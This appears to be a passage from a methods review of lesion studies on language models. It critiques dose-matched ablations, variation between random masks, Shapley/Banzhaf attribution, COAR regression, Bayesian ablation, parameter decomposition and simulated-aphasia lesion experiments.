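If the amount of damage determined behaviour, it should be possible to infer a model's lesion from its errors. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to infer the layer, the share of altered units and the noise level from a damaged LLaVA model's answers.

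Inference of the amount of damage was moderately successful, with correlations between inferred and true values of 0.77 for the share of units and 0.58 for the noise level. The inferred layer was exactly right in only 14.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and was within five layers of the true one in 77.6%.

Yang and colleagues then lesioned fresh copies of LLaVA with the inferred settings and compared the new error profiles with the originals. In one set of 4,840 lesions, they counted 79.9% of the copies as close matches. The share fell to 62.8% when they replaced the inferred layer with a random one, and to 42.4% when they kept the inferred layer but used the average amount of damage for every lesion. They conclude that a model's errors depend more on the amount of damage than on its location.

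Two features of the test bias it toward that conclusion. One in eleven of the lesion settings altered no units, and for those any layer gives the right answer. The standard for a close match was also lenient, requiring a cosine above 0.85 and a correlation above 0.90 between the two profiles. A model that named every picture would count as a close match for one that named 70% and gave no response to the rest, since their profiles have a cosine of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.91. Most copies matched more closely than that, and the average error in the group's main validation run was 4.2 percentage points per response type.

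The result also comes only from lesions that altered all seven matrices of a layer together, so it does not show whether equal damage to different components produces equal symptoms.

### Matching lesions by their effect

Roll and colleagues addressed that question by matching lesions on measured dose instead of mask rate. They used two models, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, and lesioned all seven components in four layers of each at the four nonzero rates. They measured the dose in two ways:

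- **Next-token KL divergence** measures how far the lesion changes the probabilities of the next token after the prompt.
- **Hidden-state change** measures how far the lesion moves the final layer's vector at the last token, relative to the vector's size.

They averaged each measure over the 20 prompts. For each feed-forward lesion, they then found the attention lesion in the same layer of the same model with the closest dose, whatever its mask rate. This gave $2 \times 4 \times 3 \times 4 = 96$ pairs. They repeated the matching with hidden-state change, and then with both measures together:

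| Matched on | Median difference in dose | Median profile distance, all pairs | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5% | 28.3 points | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Hidden-state change | 1% | 28.3 points | 17.0 | 46.2 |
| Both | 7% for KL, 5% for hidden state | 27.2 points | 16.7 | 39.8 |

The profiles differed even when the doses were nearly equal. A distance of 28 points could mean, for example, that four symptom rates each differed by 14 points. In 12 of the 96 pairs matched on both measures, at least one dose differed by a factor of more than 1.8, but these pairs do not explain the result. Without them, the median distance was 27.6 points.

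The overall median of 27 to 28 points describes neither model well, since Gemma's distances were around 16 and Llama's above 39. Instruction tuning may explain part of this gap. A base model hasn't been trained to follow requests, so it probably shows more symptoms to begin with, which leaves more room for differences.

These distances are also not comparable with the 3.73 points between attention and feed-forward lesions in the main experiment. Roll and colleagues got that figure by averaging the differences over many conditions before measuring their size, so differences in opposite directions cancelled. Each matched pair gives the distance between two individual lesions, without this cancellation.

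The matched distances need a baseline, because any two lesions will differ somewhat, even two attention lesions with the same dose. Roll and colleagues do not report how much. Their closest comparison is a small test on Gemma, in which different random masks on the same component at the same rate gave profiles 13.5 points apart. That test used ten symptoms and a different scorer, so it is only a rough guide, but 13.5 points is not far below the 16 to 17 points between Gemma's matched lesions. Much of that distance could therefore be ordinary variation between masks.

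Another check by Roll and colleagues gives better evidence of a consistent difference. They paired feed-forward and attention lesions from the same model and layer, with the same mask rate and similar visible damage, and averaged the differences across pairs before measuring the distance. It was 3.25 points for pairs with similar answer lengths and 4.60 for pairs with similar numbers of symptoms. Averaging the differences across the 96 dose-matched pairs in the same way would show whether they also point in a common direction.

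### What the matching leaves uncontrolled

The KL measure covers only the first token of an answer, while the symptoms come from answers of up to 80 tokens. Two lesions could change the first prediction equally, but the model might then fall into a loop with one and recover with the other.

The hidden-state measure covers one position in one layer, so two lesions could have equal scores after disturbing the earlier layers by very different amounts. It also records how far a state moved but not in which direction, so lesions with equal scores could make entirely different words more likely. A difference in direction is a real difference between lesions, not a failure to match the amount of damage, but the measure cannot distinguish it from disturbances in layers it does not cover.

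Averaging over prompts also hides how the damage is spread across them. A mean KL divergence of 0.5 over 20 prompts could come from a divergence of 0.5 on each prompt, which might slightly change every answer. It could also come from a divergence of 10 on one prompt and zero on the rest, which would ruin one answer and leave the others intact.

The partial masks also differ between the dose measurements and the original symptom scores, which affects 72 of the 96 feed-forward lesions. The other 24 use full masks, so Gate, Up and Down lesions in the same layer are identical and should have the same attention match. The 96 pairs therefore contain at most 80 distinct comparisons, from eight layers in two models.

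Roll and colleagues leave for future work a stricter test that would match on whole generated answers and on activations in every layer, across all the models. A less demanding improvement would give each damaged model the intact model's full answer and average the KL divergence over all the answer's tokens. If the same masks were then used to generate the scored answers, the KL divergence and the scores would come from the same lesion.

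## Variation between draws, and what an average over masks measures

In their main experiment, Roll and colleagues drew only one mask for each partial lesion. Two partial lesions can therefore differ in effect because of what was lesioned, such as the component or layer, or because of chance in drawing the masks. To separate these causes, a researcher has to repeat each lesion with new masks.

### The same lesion with different seeds

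Roll and colleagues tested how much results vary between masks in three small checks on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, always at a mask rate of 0.75. In the largest check, they masked Key, Gate, Up or Down in four layers with five seeds each, producing 1,600 answers to 20 prompts. They compared surface features of the text, such as its length and the share of distinct words, put on a common scale. The average distance between Key masks and feed-forward masks was 2.51 units, compared with 2.42 between two masks on the same component. Changing the mask therefore affected these features almost as much as changing the component.

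In another check, Gemma 4 E2B marked 480 answers for ten symptoms. The answers came from lesions in two layers, with three seeds each. The average distance between symptom profiles was 17.3 percentage points between Key and a feed-forward component, and 13.5 points between two masks on the same component. Each profile comes from 20 answers, so one answer changes a symptom's rate by five points. Two profiles that differ by one answer on each of seven symptoms are about 13 points apart.

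The comparison between components also contains the luck of the draw. Roll and colleagues paired lesions with the same seed, but Key and Gate have different shapes, so a shared seed does not give them a shared mask. Suppose each lesion's profile is the average profile $\mu$ for its component plus an independent deviation caused by the mask, with mean squared length $\sigma^2$. The squared distance between lesions $a$ and $b$ is then, on average,

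$$E\,\|a-b\|^2 = \|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2$$

For two masks on the same component, the first term is zero. Subtracting their squared distance from the squared distance between masks on different components therefore leaves the squared difference between the components' averages. Its square root is $\sqrt{17.3^2 - 13.5^2} \approx 10.8$ points for the symptom profiles and $\sqrt{2.51^2 - 2.42^2} \approx 0.67$ units for the surface features. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages of distances, not of squared distances. They suggest that the components differ in their symptoms, but by less than two masks on one component usually do.

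### How many draws a comparison needs

The same checks give averages for each component. The figures after ± are standard deviations between lesions:

| Component | Average answer length (20 masks) | Symptoms per answer (6 masks) |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 15.8 ± 0.9 words | 0.242 ± 0.067 |
| Gate | 17.3 ± 2.9 words | 0.275 ± 0.118 |
| Up | 16.1 ± 2.7 words | 0.267 ± 0.055 |
| Down | 16.3 ± 2.3 words | 0.192 ± 0.045 |

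Gate lesions caused 0.033 more symptoms per answer than Key lesions, which is four more symptoms in 120 answers. With $n$ masks on each component, the standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.118^2 + 0.067^2}{n}} \approx \frac{0.136}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With six masks, the standard error of the difference is 0.055, which is larger than the difference itself, so six masks are too few to tell which of the two lesions causes more symptoms. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take about 66 masks per component. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level would take about 130 masks per component.

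That estimate assumes that the whole standard deviation comes from the masks, but the six lesions of each component combine two layers with three seeds, so their spread also includes any difference between the layers. If layers accounted for half the variance, comparing Gate with Key inside each layer would halve the number of masks needed. The data on length suggest that layers account for less than that. Roll and colleagues also tested five masks in layer 10 alone, where the standard deviation was 2.8 words for Gate and 0.7 for Key, almost the same as across four layers. However, that test used only eight prompts, which makes each average noisier. A standard deviation from six lesions is also uncertain by about 30%, so 130 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

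Such a test would be feasible. With 20 prompts, 130 masks on each of two components would produce 5,200 answers, less than 5% of the number scored in the main experiment. Other outcomes need fewer masks. With the 20 masks available, the 1.6-word difference in length between Gate and Key is already 2.3 times its standard error.

The broad averages in the main experiment are much more reliable than its single lesions. Each component has 270 partial masks, one for each of 90 layers at three mask rates, and averaging over 270 independent draws reduces the effect of chance by a factor of about 16. Roll and colleagues also resampled the combinations of model, layer and mask rate to get a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 5.66 points for the 3.73-point distance between attention and feed-forward lesions. This interval already includes the variation between draws, because every combination with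 a partial mask had its own draws. Full masks, which do not vary, gave a larger distance of 8.05 points.

A claim about one component in one layer at one partial rate has no such protection. Roll and colleagues tested how well a single lesion's symptom profile identifies the kind of component masked. They trained a classifier on four of the models to distinguish attention lesions from feed-forward lesions, then tested it on the fifth. Its balanced accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences between models and layers contribute to this poor result, as does variation between masks.

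### The best draw and the typical draw

Choosing the best of many draws can mislead more than using too few. In the picture-naming study, Yang and colleagues searched their noise-damaged versions of LLaVA for ones whose errors matched those of 278 people with aphasia. They sorted responses into seven categories and counted a category as matched if the model's total was within the range by which people's own totals vary between two sittings of the test. For each patient, they chose the layer, the share of altered units and the noise level that gave the best match with any of 50 seeds. The result depends heavily on how they then summarised the seeds:

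| Damaged model compared with each patient | Patients matched in at least six categories |
|---|---|
| One setting and seed picked at random | 13.4% |
| Best of 4,000 settings for a single seed, averaged over seeds | 90.9% |
| Best setting, with the best of its 50 seeds | 97.8% |
| The same setting, with the median of its 50 seeds | 55.8% |
| Setting with the highest median over 50 seeds | 59.4% |

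The 97.8% figure supports the claim that, for almost every patient, some damaged model reproduces the profile. Claims about what a given amount of damage to a given layer does should rest on the 55.8% figure. Even when Yang and colleagues chose settings for their median result, they matched only 59.4% of patients. For the other 40% or so, no combination of layer, share and noise level reproduced the profile in most draws.

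The gap follows from probability. If a setting matches a patient in only 5% of draws, the best of 50 independent draws still matches with probability $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$. Trying more seeds therefore makes the best result weaker evidence about the setting.

Yang and colleagues searched all 4,000 settings afresh for each seed and found that the choice of seed explained only about 0.1% of the variance in the number of matched categories. They describe their matching as highly stable on this basis, but the result shows only that a search succeeds about equally often with any seed. A single setting could still give very different errors under different seeds.

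### Performance as a function of the retention probability

An average over all the draws avoids this kind of selection, but what it estimates depends on the mask rate. Suppose a model has $n$ parts, which could be weights, attention heads or layers, and a mask keeps each part independently with probability $p = 1-s$. Let $v(S)$ be the model's performance when only the parts in the set $S$ remain. The expected performance is then

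$$f(p) = \sum_{S} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|}\, v(S)$$

where the sum runs over all $2^n$ sets of parts and $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$. The average score over many draws at one mask rate estimates one point on this curve.

A researcher usually wants to know how much a particular part $i$ contributes. Under random masks, its marginal effect is the average gain from adding it to whatever else the mask has kept:

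$$\Delta_i(p) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, where the parts are players and $v(S)$ is what a coalition $S$ of players can achieve. Guillermo Owen introduced a general version of $f$ in which each player has a separate probability of joining. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the formula for $\Delta_i(p)$ as the special case in which all players join with the same probability.

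At $p = 1$, every other part is present, so $\Delta_i(1) = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all but } i)$. This is the performance lost from removing part $i$ alone, which is what ordinary one-at-a-time ablation measures.

At $p = 1/2$, every set of other parts is equally likely, so $\Delta_i(1/2)$ is the plain average of the part's contribution over all these sets. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that in a vote it equals the probability that a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

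Averaging over all retention probabilities gives the Shapley value, which Owen proved to be

$$\varphi_i = \int_0^1 \Delta_i(p)\,dp$$

The Shapley values of all the parts add up to the difference in $f$ between the intact model and one with every part removed, because the slope of $f$ at any $p$ is the sum of the marginal effects, $f'(p) = \sum_i \Delta_i(p)$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $f(1) - f(0) = \sum_i \varphi_i$. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) interprets the Shapley value as the natural choice when all players join with the same probability but that probability is unknown.

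In the experiment by Roll and colleagues, the parts are the individual weights of one matrix. Their five mask rates correspond to five points on the matrix's curve, from $f(1)$ down to $f(0)$. If symptoms hardly change between a rate of 0 and 0.25, the marginal effects of the weights add up to nearly zero while most of the matrix is present.

In the main experiment, Roll and colleagues damaged one matrix in one layer at a time, so its results are single-removal effects at the level of matrices. The averages they report for whole components are not Shapley or Banzhaf values of those components, which would require masks that remove whole matrices in random combinations. Single-removal effects could miss the importance of a matrix if another matrix can perform its function.

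### Two redundant parts

A model with two parts shows how much the retention probability $p$ matters. Suppose parts A and B do the same job, and the model scores 1 if at least one remains and 0 if both are removed. A mask removes both with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the average score is $f(p) = 1-(1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$. Part A affects the score only when B is missing, which happens with probability $1-p$.

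Removing either A or B alone does not reduce the model's performance, but removing both destroys it. A researcher who ablates one part at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the model needs neither. At $p = 1/2$ each part scores 1/2. The average of $1-p$ over all $p$ is also 1/2, so each part has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the two values add up to the full score of 1.

Random masks alone do not identify redundancy, however. If the model instead needs both parts, it works with probability $p^2$, and A makes a difference only when B is present:

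| How the parts work | $f(p)$ | Marginal effect of A | At $p=1$ | At $p=1/2$ | Averaged over $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | $2p-p^2$ | $1-p$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are necessary | $p^2$ | $p$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same whether the parts are redundant or jointly necessary. Comparing marginal effects at two mask rates would distinguish these cases, because a redundant part matters more as the mask deletes more, and a jointly necessary part matters less.

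With more copies, redundancy also becomes hard to detect at a retention probability of 1/2. If any one of $k$ identical parts is enough, part A matters only when the other $k-1$ are all missing. Its Banzhaf value is $(1/2)^{k-1}$, and its Shapley value is $1/k$. For ten copies these are about 0.002 and 0.1. A researcher who sampled masks only at a retention probability of 1/2 could easily mistake each copy for an irrelevant part.

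When a model depends on many parts at once, a random half of its parts is almost never enough for it to work, so adding one more part almost never helps and every part scores close to zero. For example, if a model needs 20 particular heads, a mask that keeps each head with probability one half spares all 20 about once in a million draws. The average over masks is informative only at mask rates where the model sometimes works and sometimes fails, which for large models usually means deleting a small fraction of the parts.

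### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used random ablations to score every part of a network at once. Their method, COAR, works on one input at a time:

1. Choose a fixed fraction of the parts at random and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the damaged network and record its margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong one.
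3. Repeat this for many random choices.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which parts were present.

The regression gives each part a coefficient, and the predicted margin is an intercept plus the coefficients of the parts that remain. With independent Bernoulli masks and enough draws, the coefficient of part $i$ is exactly its marginal effect. Since the mask entries are independent, the coefficient is the covariance between the part's mask entry $M_i$ and the performance $v$, divided by the variance of $M_i$:

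$$\frac{\text{Cov}(M_i, v)}{\text{Var}(M_i)} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta_i(p)}{p(1-p)} = \Delta_i(p)$$

This holds even if the parts interact in complicated ways. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) uses such least-squares fits to define a family of Banzhaf values for probabilities other than 1/2.

Shah and colleagues mainly studied image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which recognises objects in photographs, they scored 22,720 filters (small groups of weights that each detect a visual pattern) using 100,000 ablations, each of a random 5% of the filters. Their coefficients are therefore close to marginal effects at $p = 0.95$, where the network still works fairly often.

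They tested the scores by predicting the margin after new random ablations of the same size. The correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65. The best alternative they tried, scoring filters by removing one at a time, reached 0.34. Squaring these figures suggests that the regression explains about 42% of the variation between ablations and single removals explain about 12%. Redundancy could account for much of the gap, since single removals give redundant filters a score of zero. The comparison also favours the regression because it was fitted to ablations of the same size as those in the test, but its accuracy fell only slowly at other sizes. In a smaller network, where the regression was fitted to ablations of 10% of the parts, the correlation dropped from 0.74 to 0.68 when the test removed 15%.

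Shah and colleagues also used the scores to find filters that matter for a particular behaviour. Removing eight filters chosen this way cut ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% but preserved its overall accuracy. The researchers report that the method also made useful predictions for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

Removing a fixed number of parts makes individual draws easier to compare but limits what the regression can determine. Every ablation of ResNet-50 left exactly 21,584 filters, so raising all the coefficients by the same amount would raise every prediction by the same amount, and a lower intercept would cancel the change. The regression can therefore determine which filters matter more than others, but not their average effect without a further assumption. Bernoulli masks avoid this limit because the number of parts they remove varies.

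The method is hard to apply to single weights mainly because it needs so many draws. Shah and colleagues used about 4.4 ablations per filter in ResNet-50. At that ratio, scoring every weight in one Query matrix of Llama 3.2 1B would take more than 18 million masks, while scoring the model's 512 attention heads would take about 2,300.

A low score may also depend on how the part was disabled. Shah and colleagues stress that zeroing a part does not truly remove it, because zeroing pushes the remaining activations into unusual states. The coefficients predict the network's response to zeroing, and disabling the same parts another way could give different coefficients.

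### Inferring the mask from success

A regression coefficient summarises a part's effect in one number, so it cannot distinguish redundant parts from jointly necessary ones. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) keeps that distinction by calculating how probable each mask is given that the model succeeded, whereas ordinary ablation measures the probability of a correct answer given a mask.

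One method starts with all masks equally likely, which is the same as a Bernoulli mask with $s = 0.5$, and then weights each mask by how well the network performs under it. Necessary units are present in most of the probable masks, harmful units are mostly absent, and irrelevant units are present about half the time. A unit's importance is 1 minus the entropy of its mask entry in bits, so it is 0 for a unit that is present half the time and 1 for one that is always present or always absent.

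This is closely related to the Banzhaf value. If $R(m)$ is the weight given to mask $m$, $\bar R$ is its average over all masks and $\beta_i$ is the Banzhaf value of unit $i$ computed from $R$, then

$$P(\text{unit } i \text{ present} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta_i}{4\bar R}$$

For two redundant parts, three of the four masks succeed, and each part is present in two of those three, so the probability that a given part is present in a successful mask is 2/3. For two jointly necessary parts, only the full set succeeds, so this probability is 1. The Banzhaf value is 1/2 in both cases, but success is rarer when both parts are necessary. The joint probabilities also show that, among the successful masks for the redundant pair, B is always present when A is absent.

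Nam and colleagues measure such dependence by comparing the entropy of whole masks with the sum of the entropies of the separate entries. For the redundant pair, the whole-mask entropy is 14% lower than the sum. In the small network they studied, which predicts the properties of 350 animals, the average gap was only 4.6%, so most units contributed fairly independently.

These results depend on how the masks are weighted. Weighting by accuracy would make a mask with 95% accuracy less than twice as probable as one with 50%. Nam and colleagues weighted by the odds of success instead, which makes the first mask 19 times as probable as the second, because the results then agreed better with other measures of the network. The importance scores therefore partly reflect a practical choice that does not follow from Bayes' rule.

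Computation time is a more serious limit. The network has 24 maskable units, which gives 16.8 million masks, and testing them all on 36 tasks took nearly 100 hours on a GPU. They also trained a second network to generate masks with probability proportional to each mask's weight. It closely approximated the full calculation with about 1% of the computation. Its errors were small but statistically significant, and they expect it to become harder to train as the number of units grows. Exact calculation would be possible for the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which have 65,536 masks, but not for the individual weights in any of its matrices.

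### Random and worst-case masks in parameter decomposition

The methods so far take the parts as given, although a model's computations need not follow the boundaries of its weights, units or heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used masks to find better parts. They worked with a language model of four layers and 67 million parameters, and trained a decomposition of its 24 weight matrices as follows:

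1. Write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row of numbers.
2. Train a second network to estimate, for every piece at every token, an importance $g$ between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the pieces and the second network so that the masked model's predictions stay close to the original ones, while keeping the importances as low as possible.

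A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. These masks are therefore continuous, unlike Bernoulli masks. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 active pieces in the finished decomposition count as important for a given token.

Masking the unimportant pieces in random combinations is a stricter test than removing them all at once. If two pieces cancel each other, for example, removing both has no effect, but random combinations reveal that removing either one alone changes the output. They also keep both members of a redundant pair from being labeled unimportant, since some masks would weaken both.

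Training with random masks controls only the average error. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained this way could look accurate even though other masks were much more damaging. Suppose 500 unimportant pieces of a model each add 1 to some number in it and another 500 each subtract 1, so their total is zero. Multiplying each piece by its own random strength between 0 and 1 changes the total by about 9 (one standard deviation). A mask that removes every negative piece and keeps every positive one changes it by 500, but random sampling would almost never produce that mask.

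The training therefore also includes worst-case masks. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the unimportant pieces to make the predictions as wrong as it can, and the decomposition is trained to withstand these adjustments. This matters for model editing because the person editing chooses which pieces to remove, for instance those involved in biology. Good average behaviour under random masks does not guarantee that the model's other abilities will survive such a deliberate choice.

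Random masks degrade the finished decomposition much less than worst-case ones do. The original model's average loss on new text was 2.71, and random masks raised it to 2.84, about the model's loss after 27% of its training. Under worst-case masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320.

Full resistance to such masks may be the wrong goal. In the example with 1,000 pieces, the small contributions could be harmless interference between computations the model is not using, and a worst-case mask would make them look important. In their evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues limit this problem by requiring one set of strengths to work against a whole batch of texts, so the optimiser has to find systematic faults. They leave open how much resistance is enough, and suggest judging it by the removals people would want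 to make.

The same gap between average and worst case exists in lesion studies with Bernoulli masks. If none of 50 random masks at a given rate makes a model fail, up to about 6% of all masks at that rate could still make it fail, at the 95% confidence level. For a matrix with millions of weights, even a far smaller share would include an enormous number of masks.

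## Random masks compared with deterministic zeroing

The simplest alternative to a partial mask is to zero a chosen part completely, which for a single matrix is the same as a full mask. Zeroing tests how the model performs without that part, while a partial mask tests how well it tolerates scattered loss. If the model fails after losing a random half of Key's weights, the other half was not enough for the task. But because the deleted weights were chosen at random, the failure is little evidence of what any of them do. Estimating the contribution of particular parts from random masks requires averages or regressions over many draws.

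### A whole matrix or the same number of scattered weights

Roll and colleagues tested how much the placement of the deletions matters. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, they zeroed all of Key or all of Gate in layers 0 to 12. They then deleted the same number of weights at random positions instead, with three draws for each:

| Weights deleted | Mean answer length in words | Distinct words ÷ all words |
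|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 0.471 |
| All of Key in layers 0–12 (3.8 million) | 2.9 | 0.155 |
| 3.8 million at random | 27.3 | 0.475 |
| All of Gate in layers 0–12 (103.5 million) | 1.0 | 0.050 |
| 103.5 million at random | 36.3 | 0.500 |

Another table in the paper gives 26.5 words instead of 36.3 for the random deletions matched to Gate. By either figure, the answers were about as long as the intact model's or longer, whereas zeroing Gate reduced them to a single word.

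Zeroing Key and applying the random mask delete the same number of weights but do very different amounts of damage. The seven matrices of those 13 layers hold about 350 million weights, so spreading 3.8 million deletions evenly over them gives a mask rate of only about 1%. If the terms of each sum are uncorrelated, a mask at that rate rotates a matrix's output by about 6°, whereas zeroing Key stops half of the model's layers from selecting positions at all. The control shows that the number of deleted weights does not determine the damage, but it cannot show that Key is unusually important. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that the control does not match the size of the functional disturbance.

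The random deletions matched to Gate are more severe. They have a mask rate of about 30% across the same layers and rotate each output by about 33°. Of the resulting answers, 97% had at least one symptom, compared with 90% after zeroing Gate. The answers were still of normal length, which suggests that the model has considerable tolerance to scattered loss, though length is a crude measure.

Symptoms also appeared at similar rates under the two kinds of lesion to Key, in 80% of answers with Key zeroed and 83% with random deletions. The rates from the second scoring model, Gemma 4 E2B, were also close, at 20% and 17%. It found repetition loops in 10% of the answers with Key zeroed and in none with random deletions, but that 10% is only two of 20 answers.

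Part of the test compares two random lesions that differ mainly in how concentrated they are. Deleting 75% of the Key weights in layers 0 to 12 cut the average answer to 18.2 words, while the average was 25.9 words when the same number of deletions was scattered. Concentration therefore seems to matter even when the weights are chosen at random.

A stricter control for Key would be to zero Value in the same layers. The two matrices are the same size in Gemma 3 1B, so both the number of deletions and their concentration would match. Another option is to raise the rate of scattered deletions until they change the next-token probabilities as much as zeroing Key does.

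### Selected units and random units

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* compares selected units with an equal number of random units of the same kind. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers and 64 experts per layer, the units are individual experts. In the related dense model OLMo, they are feed-forward neurons.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia, who speak in short, effortful phrases with few function words, or Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but convey little. For each unit, they summed the absolute value of each weight times its gradient over all training steps. They then damaged the 0.5% to 2% of units with the highest totals. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of the 1,024 experts.

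They measured the harm with text versions of items from the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored out of 100. Both kinds of lesion lowered the score more as more units were damaged, and damaging the selected units lowered it more than damaging the same number of random ones. At 2%, models with random lesions still scored fairly well. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with random damage replied "YES, I am doing well today." With the Broca-linked experts damaged, it replied only "Yes".

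These scores come from lesions that overwrote the units' weights with new random values. They support selecting units by rank, but they do not show how zeroing the same units would affect the score.

The random control also does not explain why the selected units matter. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert receives gradients only from the tokens that the router sends to it. The ranking therefore favours experts that process many tokens, while a random choice includes many that process few. Damaging the heavily used experts should do more harm even if they have no special link to aphasia. A better control would be to rank the units in the same way after fine-tuning on healthy speech, then compare the lesions.

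The clinical threshold adds little evidence here. Scores below 93.8 on the test count as aphasia, and the intact models scored 93.97 to 94.82, so a loss of about one point is enough to cross the threshold.

### Searching for a lesion with a chosen effect

In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, researchers went further and used the model's output to guide the choice of attention heads. They trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, three classes of aphasic speech and "model scrambles", meaning machine failures such as loops and stray brackets. Their search has three steps:

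1. Zero each head alone and rank the heads by how probable the classifier finds the target type of speech in the model's answer.
2. Zero the heads together in that order, adding one at a time, until the target's probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore heads that the lesion does not need to stay above 0.5.

The 42 settings combine seven models, two tasks (telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich) and three targets (aphasia of any type, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia). The search reached its target in 38 of the settings. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels on 90% of the lesioned answers.

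One of the competing searches used random masks. It gave each head its own probability of deletion, drew 64 masks per round, and moved the probabilities towards the heads that the best masks had deleted. This is a Bernoulli mask over heads with rates that the search learns. It succeeded in 23 settings, and the results differed sharply between model families:

| Models | Settings | Ranked heads | Random masks over heads |
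|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-2 XL | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 2 chat | 12 | 11 | 0 |

The number of heads cannot fully explain the gap, since two of the Pythia models have 1,024 heads, as many as the smaller Llama model. Random sampling cannot fully explain it either, since the same sampling method succeeded in 36 settings when each part was a group of important weights in one feed-forward matrix. However, six of those lesions produced repetitive text.

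The 38 successes show that a suitable lesion exists, much as the best of many random draws does, but not that the chosen heads normally perform the function that seems to fail. The search selects heads using one answer to one prompt and judges success on that same answer. On other prompts, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the targeted type in only 1 of 184 scored answers. They did cause general damage. The median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions fell from 8.5 to 4 with the lesions that reached their targets.

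The lesions also depended on almost their exact set of heads. Restoring a single head while the model read the prompt undid the targeted effect for a median of 83% of a lesion's heads. The classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambles and 13% as healthy speech. A result this sensitive to one head is poor evidence that the set is a distinct module for grammar or meaning.

### Noise and two kinds of deletion

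Yang and colleagues compared three ways of damaging units in LLaVA when they were developing their picture-naming study. All three picked the units at random, so the comparison concerns the kind of damage and not the choice of target. For each method, they searched for lesions that reproduced the errors of 81 people with aphasia, an earlier and smaller group than the 278 in the main study. A match meant agreement in at least six of seven response categories:

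| | Noise | "Ablation" | "Zero" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Patients matched, detailed results | 80.7% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Patients matched, summary table | 99.9% | 84.6% | 91.1% |
| Matched in all seven categories, detailed results | 36.5% | 26.5% | 6.7% |
| Variation between seeds, summary table | 5.3% | 9.5% | 23.6% |

Variation here is the standard deviation across seeds divided by the mean. The unequal numbers of seeds make these figures harder to compare, and six seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

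The inconsistency between the two sets of match rates is a bigger problem. The supplement says that the methods rank the same way in both, but "zero" ranks above "ablation" in the summary and slightly below it in the detailed results. The 99.9% figure also conflicts with the reported range. If one of the ten seeds matched only 74 of the 81 patients, the mean could be at most 99.1%. The detailed results give separate figures for the variation between seeds, about 6%, 13% and 29%. Noise ranks first on both measures in both sets, so its position is more certain.

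Yang and colleagues also don't make clear how "ablation" differs from "zero". They say that ablation removes weights from the computation and sets them to zero, while zero perturbation replaces them with zeros and keeps the architecture. They add that both silence the units completely. If so, the two should have the same effect on the same units. Yet ablation matched an average of 21.5 patients in all seven categories and zero perturbation matched 5.4, with standard deviations of about four patients. Different seeds are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two procedures probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

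The search may favour noise. It covered 11 noise levels, 10 shares of units and 40 layers, which gives 4,400 distinct settings for noise. Deletion has no noise level, so it had only 400. If each patient gets the best match from the whole search, noise has more chances to provide it.

These results do not show that noise is better than a Bernoulli mask on weights, because both deletion methods removed whole units from all seven matrices of a layer. This damage is much more concentrated than that from scattered deletions in one matrix. A comparison with weight masks would need equal numbers of settings and seeds, and lesions that disturbed the model by similar amounts.

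### Zero as an unnatural value

One objection to all deletion methods is that they create internal states that did not occur in training. For example, if a component always outputs a number between 9 and 11, later layers are trained on values near 10. Setting the output to zero removes both the small variation that carried information about the text and the constant that later layers depend on. The model may fail because the constant is missing, even if it hardly used the variation.

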